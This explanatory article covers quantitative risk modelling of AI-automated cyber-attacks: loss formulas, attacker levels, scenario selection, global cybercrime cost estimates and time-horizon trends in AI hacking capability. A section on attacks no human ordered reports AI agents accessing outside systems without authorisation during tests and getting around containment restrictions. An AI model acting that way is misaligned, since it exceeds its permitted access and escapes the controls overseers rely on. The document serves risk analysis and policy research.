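# Quantitative risk modelling of AI-automated cyber-attacks

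## What a quantitative model of AI cyber-attack risk contains

Quantitative risk modelling of AI-automated cyber-attacks estimates how much more harm will follow if AI systems become able to do more of an attack. These systems are mainly large language models that can write code, run programs and act on the results. Criminals and states attacked computers long before such systems existed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, cites an estimate of the damage from cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A modeller therefore has to estimate a change in harm that is already large. To do this, the modeller builds a risk model, which sets out the steps by which a capability leads to harm and gives each step a number or a range.

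### The steps of an attack, and how many of them AI performs

A ransomware attack on a small manufacturing firm might begin at the internet-facing server that staff use to log in from home. The server's software contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers never intended. The makers have released a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but the firm has not installed it. A criminal group scans the internet for servers of this type, finds the firm's, and runs an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. The exploit gives the group an ordinary user's access to the firm's systems. The group then gets an administrator's password, moves to the machines that hold the accounts and backups, and installs malware (software written to do harm) that encrypts every file it can reach. Finally, it demands payment for the key to decrypt the files.

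Each of these stages is an attack step. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, groups such steps into types called tactics, including "initial access", "privilege escalation" (getting the administrator's password) and "lateral movement" (spreading to other machines). Murray and colleagues use 14 of these tactics. Modellers treat the steps separately because an attack fails if any necessary step fails, and because AI may help a lot with one step and hardly at all with another.

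AI can automate part or all of this sequence. It may do a single step, such as adapting a published exploit to the firm's server, while a person does the rest. It may carry out several steps in a row, from the first foothold to control of the network, while a person picks the victim and handles the ransom. Or it may carry out the whole attack after a person gives it only a goal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds towards the upper end of this range. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, by automating them end to end against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches "Critical" if it can, without human intervention, produce working exploits for zero-days (flaws the software's makers do not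 yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches "Critical" if it can devise and execute a novel attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI released its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra needs no step-by-step human direction to discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, provided it has suitable tools and access. That is a high degree of automation, but the ransomware attack above also requires choosing a victim who will pay and collecting the money.

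### Risk and its four factors

The usual definition of risk in engineering comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* argues that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario forms a triplet with its likelihood and severity, and the risk is the full set of triplets. The paper distinguishes risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. In these terms, a highly capable AI model is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on who can use it and against what defences.

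For a single scenario, such as ransomware against small firms, the basic formula is:

**annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

These four quantities are the risk factors. A modeller estimates them twice, first for a baseline in which attackers gain no significant benefit from AI, and then for attackers who have a given AI system. The difference between the two sets of estimates is the uplift. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

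| Risk factor | Baseline | With AI | With AI and faster patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Annual loss | $20 million | $72 million | $36 million |

No factor more than doubles in the second column, but the loss rises by a factor of 3.6 because the changes multiply. Errors multiply too, so an analyst who overestimates each of the four factors by 50% will overstate the loss by a factor of about five.

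The probability of success is itself a product of the success rates at each step. Suppose the criminals get into one firm in ten that they try, obtain an administrator's rights in half of those cases, spread to the important machines in half of the remainder, and then encrypt the files four times out of five. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 gives the 2% in the table. An AI system that made encryption always succeed would raise the probability only to 2.5%, because that step seldom fails. One that raised the rate of entry from 10% to 15% would bring it to 3%. Automating a reliable step can still increase a different factor, the number of attempts, by saving the criminals time.

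*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting attackers and attempts separately. AI can draw in people who would never have tried an attack, and it can also speed up those who already make a living from it. A single figure for the frequency of attacks would not distinguish these two effects. But when experts estimate many narrow quantities, they may each picture a different attack, and the combined figure may not describe any coherent attack.

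A loss computed in this way is an average, and Kaplan and Garrick objected to treating an average as the risk. A hundred incidents a year at $200,000 each and a one-in-a-hundred annual chance of a $2 billion catastrophe both average $20 million a year, but no insurer or government would regard them as the same. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for every amount of damage, the probability of exceeding it. They also conceded that no list of scenarios is complete, and suggested adding a category, with its own probability, for scenarios the analysts have not thought of.

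All four factors change from year to year, driven by AI capability, attackers' access to it, and defenders' responses. AI capability affects how often the steps succeed and how quickly attackers can repeat them. Access matters as much as capability, because a system that only its developer can run doesn't add to the number of criminals, whereas all of them can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. In the last column of the table, defenders install patches sooner and halve the rate of entry, which halves the loss but leaves it well above the baseline. The factors also affect one another. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and firms spend more on security after heavy losses, so a modeller who adjusts each factor separately can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

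### Why a capability threshold is not a measure of harm

AI developers already have a way to handle dangerous capabilities without estimating losses. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives its general form: if a model has capability X (the "tripwire"), safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Much of the appeal is political, because people who expect the danger soon can agree with those who never expect it on what should happen if it comes. The tests are usually easier than the real task, so a developer can also leave a margin and act when the tripwire seems near.

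On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after several days of internal tests, it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It introduced stricter isolation, network restrictions and monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Four weeks later, it released the model with stronger protections against misuse.

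This sequence did not require anyone to estimate how many attacks Astra would add or how many the safeguards would prevent. The OpenAI framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Company leaders judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, based on the evidence before them.

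Murray and colleagues object that nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk unless someone measures it. They add that developers tend to consider capabilities one at a time, although two modest ones may be dangerous in combination. Similarly, the second and third columns of the invented table describe the same AI system with the same test scores, but one loss is twice the other.

The if-then rule is still reasonable, because a company can apply it within days of a test result. A risk model needs evidence on all four factors, most of which lies outside the company, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. But the rule only specifies what a developer does next, not how much harm remains afterwards, which a risk model is meant to estimate.

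### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators once faced the same gap. According to *WASH-1400*, an official history (Bartel, 2016), the US Atomic Energy Commission long relied on lists of "credible" accidents. Designers had to plan for a loss of outside power, for example, but could ignore a meteor strike. Nobody had a reliable estimate of how likely the worst accidents were. Some experts refused to give a probability for a 1957 study of the consequences of such accidents, because a number would suggest that one could be found. A contractor later estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The commission found this unhelpful and shelved the study that the estimate was meant to rescue.

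In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission tried again on a much larger scale. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Saul Levine of the commission's staff led a team of more than 50 people that produced the Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. The team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it, and calculated a probability for each sequence leading to a damaged core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published the study in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

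Critics attacked the figures, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study greatly understated their margins of error. Data were thin, and the study team had no good way to quantify common-cause failures, in which one mistake disables several supposedly independent safeguards. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and declared the overall estimate of risk unreliable, but it supported wider use of the method (NRC, 1979). Staff could use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

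Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with a small loss of coolant, which the operators made worse. WASH-1400 had not foreseen the exact sequence, but it had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk when most safety work concentrated on large pipe breaks. The NRC's historian credits the accident with saving the method (*The Reactor Safety Study*, 2011). A second major study in 1990, with about 15 more years of data, reached similar results but found plants somewhat safer. In 1995 the NRC called for more use of probabilistic risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed.

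SaferAI's researchers take this history as a model for AI, and part of it applies well. WASH-1400 was more useful for identifying the main sources of risk than for its overall risk estimate, and the same may prove true of early cyber models. Common causes of failure are a problem in both fields, since one flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of firms at once. But attackers, unlike faulty valves, look for the weakest target and adapt when defences improve, so past failure rates are a poorer guide in cybersecurity than in a power station.

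### Projections and forecasts

Estimating how much harm AI-automated attacks will cause in 2028 requires a conditional projection, which is an estimate of the loss to expect if attackers have a system of a given ability. It also requires a forecast of when such a system will exist, which calls for different evidence.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a language model can solve every task in a test up to a certain difficulty, and then to estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given step. Repeating the question at several levels of difficulty produces a curve relating test performance to each risk factor. The curve has no dates, so to estimate the loss for a particular year, an analyst weights the projected loss at each level of capability by the forecast probability that AI will have reached it. For example, if there is a 25% chance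 of a level that implies $72 million in losses and a 75% chance of one that implies $30 million, the expected loss is $40.5 million.

Separating dated forecasts from conditional projections is useful because forecasts go out of date quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. In response, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* took a conditional approach, committing the company to plan as though each new model could reach the High level, without predicting which one would. Less than a year later, OpenAI had released a model at the Critical level. A jump like that makes a dated forecast obsolete, but readers can still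 use a conditional projection by looking up its estimate for the higher capability level.

The curve can still change over time. A system that can break into most unpatched servers will do more damage when many servers are unpatched and any criminal can download the system than when neither is true. A projection conditional on capability alone therefore includes an assumption about access and defence, usually that both stay as they were when the experts gave their estimates.

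## Choosing the attacks to model and estimating losses without AI

The four-factor formula describes one kind of attack at a time, so a modeller has to choose which kinds to include. Teenagers who guess a classmate's password are far more common than states that plant malware in a foreign power grid, and they do far less damage when they succeed, so no single set of values for the four factors can describe both. After choosing specific attacks, the modeller estimates the baseline loss from each. Any error in these baselines carries through to the estimate of how much loss AI adds.

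### Narrowing by attacker, target and method

Murray and colleagues define an attack by its attacker, target and method. They also considered the attacker's motive and the strength of the target's defences, but decided that the attacker, target and method largely determine both. For example, a gang that encrypts a firm's files wants money, and a large bank usually has better defences than a small shop.

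Starting from official US and UK lists of critical sectors, the researchers sorted targets into four groups: organisations with money or valuable data, such as banks and hospitals; those that interest spies, such as defence contractors; those that depend on industrial control systems, such as electricity and water companies; and transport and emergency services. For methods, they started with a list drawn from real cases in which attackers had tried to use AI. Some entries covered only part of an attack. Phishing, for example, uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords or install malware, but the attacker still has to do something with the access. So, with advice from security experts, the researchers defined complete attacks, such as ransomware or the sabotage of industrial equipment.

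They classify attackers using a scale of operational capacity from RAND, a US research organisation. The scale rates operations from OC1 to OC5 by the people, time and money behind them. Halstead and Righetti (2026) give rough counts of the attackers whose best operations fall at each level in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

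| Level | Resources behind one operation | Typical attacker | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional knowledge, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group | 100–1,000 |
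| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | The US, China and Russia | About 5 |

The counts come from a small survey of security experts and forecasters, and some of the ranges span a factor of ten. Halstead and Righetti also treat each state as one attacker, however many hacking teams it employs.

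Attackers are far more numerous at OC1 than at higher levels, so AI that raised the abilities of even a small share of them could greatly enlarge the more capable groups. If an AI system enabled one in a hundred OC1 attackers to run OC3 operations, it would add 10,000 attackers to a group that now has at most 1,000. These counts cover everyone with the ability, so to get the "number of attackers" in the risk formula, a modeller still has to estimate how many of those people would want to carry out the attack in question.

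### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Five levels of attacker, four groups of target and six methods would already give 120 combinations. Murray and colleagues used four rules to cut these down to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks with a long record, such as ransomware against companies, and dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only attacks for which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference to the success rate, the number of attempts or the choice of target. Finally, they removed scenarios that closely resembled one another.

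| | Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Gain access to a mailbox, then alter a genuine invoice to redirect the payment |
| 2 | Data breach | OC2 | Small and medium-sized organisations with sensitive data | Buy stolen passwords, copy data and threaten to publish it |
| 3 | Initial access broker | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Install password-stealing malware through phishing, then sell the passwords |
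| 4 | Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flood a service with traffic for hours or days, sometimes for ransom |
| 5 | Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | Firms with 75–250 employees | Exploit a public-facing web application, then steal and encrypt data |
| 6 | Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Firms with many hundreds to a few thousand employees | As in scenario 5 |
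| 7 | Sabotage, smaller infrastructure | OC4 | For example, a regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers | Move from the office network to the control systems and cause power cuts |
| 8 | Sabotage, large infrastructure | OC4 | For example, an electricity company with 7–9 million customers | As in scenario 7 |
| 9 | Espionage | OC5 | A large aerospace and weapons contractor | Steal designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

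Each scenario comes with real examples, such as an invoice fraud in which a man posed as a construction company's employee and diverted $470,000. The researchers paired the two ransomware scenarios, and likewise the two sabotage scenarios, to look for signs that AI helps the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. The ransomware gang hopes for an average payment of about $100,000 from a small firm and $1 million from a large one.

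Because Murray and colleagues kept only attacks for which they expected AI to help, the average uplift across the nine is probably higher than the uplift across all cybercrime. Multiplying that average by the world's total losses would overstate the effect of AI. They acknowledge that they often had to narrow a scenario to model it accurately, which makes the change in total risk hard to estimate.

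The rule against unrealistic combinations may lead to an underestimate. Hobbyists generally can't attack critical infrastructure today, but AI could give them the means. Including such attacks is mathematically difficult because their baseline number is close to zero, and no percentage increase turns zero into a positive number. A modeller would have to estimate the future number directly. Attacks that nobody has thought of yet are even harder to model, and Murray and colleagues say that modelling them would need a different method.

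Criminals also divide up the work, so it is not always clear where one scenario ends. An initial access broker sells passwords to other criminals, and much of the damage occurs only when a buyer uses them. Murray and colleagues modelled the broker's work in detail but estimated what buyers do next much more roughly, considering only ransomware. Anyone who adds up losses across scenarios has to avoid counting the same ransom for both the broker and the ransomware gang that buys from it.

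### Frequent crimes, rare disasters and harm beyond money

Ordinary cybercrime does most of its harm through volume. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 attack that was among the costliest ever, did about $10 billion in damage, while cybercrime as a whole costs hundreds of billions of dollars every year. AI companies' safety policies mostly concentrate on single catastrophes. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, another GovAI study, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) warn that these policies may therefore miss harm spread across many smaller attacks. An AI system that made every fraudster and ransomware gang somewhat more productive could add $100 billion a year to losses without causing any single catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers may be broader, since it lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk to assess, which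 they argue could include a large rise in smaller attacks.

Rare disasters still need their own models because attacks that have happened only once or twice, unlike frequent crimes, leave almost no statistics. In their worm study, Halstead and Righetti examine a single type of attack, malware that spreads by itself and destroys or encrypts data on many computers. They chose it partly because they think one narrow technical skill holds most attackers back, so testing an AI system for that skill would be informative about the risk. They leave out espionage, physical damage and losses below $1 billion. Their account of this one danger is more detailed than SaferAI's account of any of its nine, but it provides no basis for comparison with fraud or ordinary ransomware.

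Both groups measure harm in dollars, which makes scenarios comparable but leaves out much of the harm. Murray and colleagues' examples of data theft include the breach at Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider. The cost of repairing the company's systems is a poor measure of the harm to patients whose therapy records a stranger has read. Espionage is also hard to price, because a victim may not know for years what the spies took or how they used it.

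Financial losses and other kinds of harm can even move in opposite directions. Lukosiute and colleagues cite United Nations estimates that gangs may be holding about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. If AI systems become cheaper and better at this work, the gangs may want fewer captives even as scam victims lose more money, but they may want more captives if AI makes each one more productive.

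### Attacks that no human ordered

Every scenario in SaferAI's list starts with a person or group that wants to attack someone. But in 2026, several organisations disclosed attacks by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that nobody had directed at the victims. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) acknowledged that their models had accessed real computer systems without authorisation during research or security tests. OpenAI's agents had got around the restrictions meant to contain them. The other three companies blamed faulty test set-ups that left the models connected to the internet.

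A similar incident occurred in July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during one AISI evaluation, and that AISI knew of no real-world harm. The tests in these cases generally required the models to practise hacking, but nobody had asked them to attack outside organisations.

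The four-factor formula can cover such attacks if the modeller replaces the number of criminals with the number of agents at work and the share of them that attack something outside their task. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) offers a rough starting point. It reported that Anthropic's review of its own tests found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000.

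That rate is a poor guide to everyday use. The models were working on hacking exercises, and Anthropic ran them without the monitoring and filters it usually applies to its public products. But many of the runs probably gave the model no internet access, so the rate among runs with access may be much higher. Damage per success also needs a new estimate, because an agent that breaks into a company to complete a task doesn't demand a ransom.

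The usual statistics could also miss losses of this kind. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws and exposes confidential data. The loss may not fit an insurance policy's definition of an attack, because there is no conventional hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the outset. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on.

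Reuters found no reported damage from the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed by August 2026, so omitting such attacks probably makes little difference to an estimate of current losses. Omitting them could matter much more in a projection for 2028, when companies may be running far more agents.

### The baseline for a single scenario

In the baseline for each of their nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues assume that any AI the attackers have can't solve even the easiest task in the tests that the risk model later uses to measure AI capability. They take their figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press, and an expert reviews each completed model. Much of the data is two or three years old, which is partly an advantage because most of it predates criminals' widespread use of AI.

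The assumption is not strictly true even for those years. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two tests. The error is probably small, since solving a few easy exercises is much easier than helping with a real attack.

A larger problem is that hardly anyone records failed attacks. Criminals reveal little about their work, and usually only their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and many keep quiet to protect their reputations. There is therefore little data on how many attacks are attempted, or on how often a given type of attacker completes a given step against a given type of target.

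Even when modellers know the total loss and the number of victims, they can't tell how much AI could raise the success rate unless they also know the number of attempts. Suppose that ransomware gangs succeed against 100 small firms a year. They might have made 5,000 attempts with a 2% success rate, or 200 attempts with a 50% success rate. The baseline loss is the same in both cases, but an AI system that made every attempt succeed would multiply it by 50 in the first case and only by two in the second.

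Expert review only partly makes up for the missing data. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who see a finished model may stay close to its numbers, and suggest having several experts build separate models and compare them. This would cost more but would show how much the baseline depends on who builds it.

### The worldwide cost of cybercrime

An estimate of total cybercrime losses provides a rough check on these baselines, because no set of scenarios can cost more than all cybercrime combined. It can also be used to convert a percentage increase into dollars. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of all or part of the total. They took seven directly from sources and derived the other 20 from surveys, complaints to the authorities, cryptocurrency payments and similar evidence. Published figures for the worldwide cost range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars.

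The highest figures mostly don't measure actual losses. In 2018, RAND published three models with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two estimate what attackers could destroy or steal if they succeeded everywhere, without accounting for the probability that they will try. The second counts all of a company's assets as vulnerable, including physical ones such as a cornfield. The third applies the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents to whole industries, although such databases mainly contain unusually severe cases. Its total would equal about 22% of the world's economic output.

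Security companies also have an incentive to publish large estimates, because these attract publicity. eSentire, for example, put the cost of cybercrime for 2024 at $9.5 trillion, which the GovAI review lists among the estimates with no published method. The figure may still be right, but nobody can check it without the method.

Official complaint figures understate losses because most victims never complain. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. Its head estimated that only 10% to 12% of US victims filed complaints in 2016. If victims report 10% of cases, and losses in other countries are proportional to the size of their economies, the worldwide total is about $630 billion. If they report 90%, it is $70 billion. The higher figure may be an overestimate, since people who lose a lot of money are probably more likely to report it. Neither figure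 includes the cost of repairs or prevention.

For their own estimate, Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys that ask a large random sample of people or businesses whether they have been victims, because these don't rely on those who chose to complain. Their estimate is the sum of three amounts.

**Businesses.** In a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% had identified a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had suffered a harmful result, such as stolen money or lost files. The worst incident cost the affected businesses £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures and converting to dollars gives about $726 for each business in the country, including those that lost nothing. The researchers then scale this up:

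**$726 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion**

The factor of 3 covers incidents other than the worst one, and 1.4 million is the number of UK businesses with employees. The factor of 1.8 adds the public sector, and 32 is the ratio of the world economy to the UK's. Lukosiute and colleagues round the result to $200 billion.

The researchers chose the figure of 3 by judgement, and the worldwide estimate depends heavily on it. Businesses that identified a breach or attack experienced about 20 a year on average. If only the worst one cost anything, the worldwide figure would be about $59 billion, and if all 20 were equally bad, it would be almost $1.2 trillion. The researchers think the true figure is closer to the lower one, because a few serious incidents probably account for most of the damage. The average cost is also uncertain. Fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees supplied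 cost data, so including or excluding one very large company could change the average considerably.

**Individuals.** A 2020 survey of about 10,000 US adults asked about six kinds of cybercrime, including bank and card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. The average loss was $49 per adult per year, of which $38 came from bank and card fraud that affected only about 1% of respondents. The calculation adjusts for inflation, for crimes that the survey left out, for the US adult population and for the rest of the world:

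**$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion**

Lukosiute and colleagues give the result as $240 billion in one place, but their formula gives $207 billion, and they use $200 billion in the final total. More seriously, the formula divides by 0.30, the share of cybercrime against individuals that the six categories cover, but elsewhere they put this share at 14% for 2024, down from 30% in 2019. Dividing by 0.14 would raise the figure for individuals to about $444 billion. The 30% share is based on the number of crimes, and they concede that the amount of money lost may be a better measure because investment and cryptocurrency fraud have grown so much. The $200 billion may therefore be too low, though subtracting any money that victims later recovered would lower the estimate.

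**Defence.** Three market research firms put worldwide spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. The researchers use $200 billion as a rough midpoint. Some of this pays for repairs after attacks, which the business figure already includes. The researchers don't know how much, so they assume half and count the remaining $100 billion as defence.

Together, the three amounts come to about $500 billion a year. Lukosiute and colleagues think there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The outline of their study gives a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion, but the final calculation doesn't support it. Changing the figure for individuals from 30% to 14% would alone raise the total to about $740 billion, well above the narrower range but within the wider one.

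Much of this total is extrapolated from two rich countries. About 97% of the business figure and three-quarters of the figure for individuals are losses outside the countries where the surveys took place. Scaling by economic output assumes that a dollar of output attracts the same amount of crime everywhere, although defences, laws and criminals' preferences differ between countries. For example, the security company Kaspersky finds below-average levels of ransomware in Russia and neighbouring countries, probably because many of the gangs operate from Russia.

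The total also includes online fraud. Lukosiute and colleagues count it because criminals often commit it with data from earlier breaches, but some frauds require no hacking. A modeller interested only in AI that breaks into computer systems would need a smaller baseline.

These uncertainties affect how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to do a given amount of harm. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% increase on $500 billion would add $100 billion a year, while a 2% increase would add $10 billion. Across their 90% interval, an extra $100 billion could be anything from a 10% increase to a doubling. A fifth of the central estimate is defence spending, which would not necessarily rise in proportion to attacks. If only the other $400 billion rose, it would have to rise by 25% to add $100 billion.

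### Why losses without AI become harder to observe

GovAI's $500 billion estimate of the current cost of cybercrime includes any losses that AI has already caused. A modeller would have to subtract these losses to get a baseline without AI, but their size is uncertain. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* gives one indication. In the company's 2026 report on data breaches, attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, up 56% on the previous year. These breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general.

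IBM sells security services, so the concern about vendors' incentives applies here too. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show how many of these breaches would have happened without AI. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a phishing email might otherwise have written it by hand. The higher average cost also doesn't prove that AI made the attacks more damaging, since the gangs that adopt AI first may already pursue richer victims.

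The alternative is to use data from before attackers adopted AI, as Murray and colleagues largely do. But cybercrime also changes for reasons other than AI. Ransom payments can rise or fall sharply from one year to the next, and gangs change their methods. Cl0p, for example, used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now often only steals them. The longer modellers rely on data from 2023, the more of these changes they will wrongly attribute to AI. The GovAI total already combines a 2020 survey of individuals with business and spending data from 2024 and 2025.

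Modellers also disagree about the baseline. Murray and colleagues compare future losses with those in a world where AI gives attackers no benefit, while Halstead and Righetti's worm study uses a world where AI stops improving after 2025. Suppose a type of attack would cost $100 million a year without AI, costs $120 million with the AI of 2025, and will cost $180 million with a future system. The uplift is 80% against Murray and colleagues' baseline and 50% against Halstead and Righetti's, even though the forecast loss is the same.

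## Measuring attack capability and projecting it forward

To estimate how far AI will push losses above the baseline, a modeller needs to measure how much of an attack AI systems can carry out and how fast that share is rising. Many researchers use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. It has no upper limit, and groups with different tests can at least compare their results in the same unit. Test scores are harder to compare, because 50% on one test doesn't mean the same as 50% on another, and harder to project, because they can't pass 100%. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, put AI systems' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks at under 9% in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, a rise that can't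 continue at that rate for long.

### How researchers build a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and AISI and others have applied it to hacking. The researchers begin by finding out how long each task in a set takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of self-contained tasks in which the solver has to find and exploit a weakness, for example by attacking a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. AISI timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest.

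The researchers then run each AI model on every task and record how often it succeeds. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so a falling curve fits the results fairly well. A common choice is:

**P(L) = 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ H₅₀)^k)**

Here L is the time a human expert needs, H₅₀ is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H₅₀ is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is two hours but its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes, so one group's 50% figure is not directly comparable with another group's 80% figure.

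Finally, the researchers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

**H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ T)**

H₀ is the horizon at the starting date, t is the number of months since then, and T is the doubling time.

AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Its 80% time horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The 16-minute figure measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model runs, and it applies only to tasks similar to those in AISI's suite.

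### Published doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success rates. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

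Extrapolating from Sonnet 4.5 with a doubling time of 4.7 months gives a time horizon of under an hour in May 2026. By then, Mythos Preview was solving all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the same token limit. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat weaker than the best models of its day, in which case this comparison exaggerates the gap, but AISI also found that the new models substantially exceeded its own trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

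In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, the independent researcher Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks. In a later update, Peters reported a doubling time of roughly five months and a 50% time horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Peters also listed as weaknesses that each model had only one try at each task, that the human completion times came largely from AI-assisted guesses, and that all the longer tasks were capture-the-flag exercises.

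Lyptus Research, an AI safety group that grew out of this work, ran a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that the 50% time horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026.

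| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Peters, mid-2025 | Hacking | Up to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, long trend | Hacking | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, recent trend | Hacking | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
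| METR's data, as analysed by AISI | Software engineering | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

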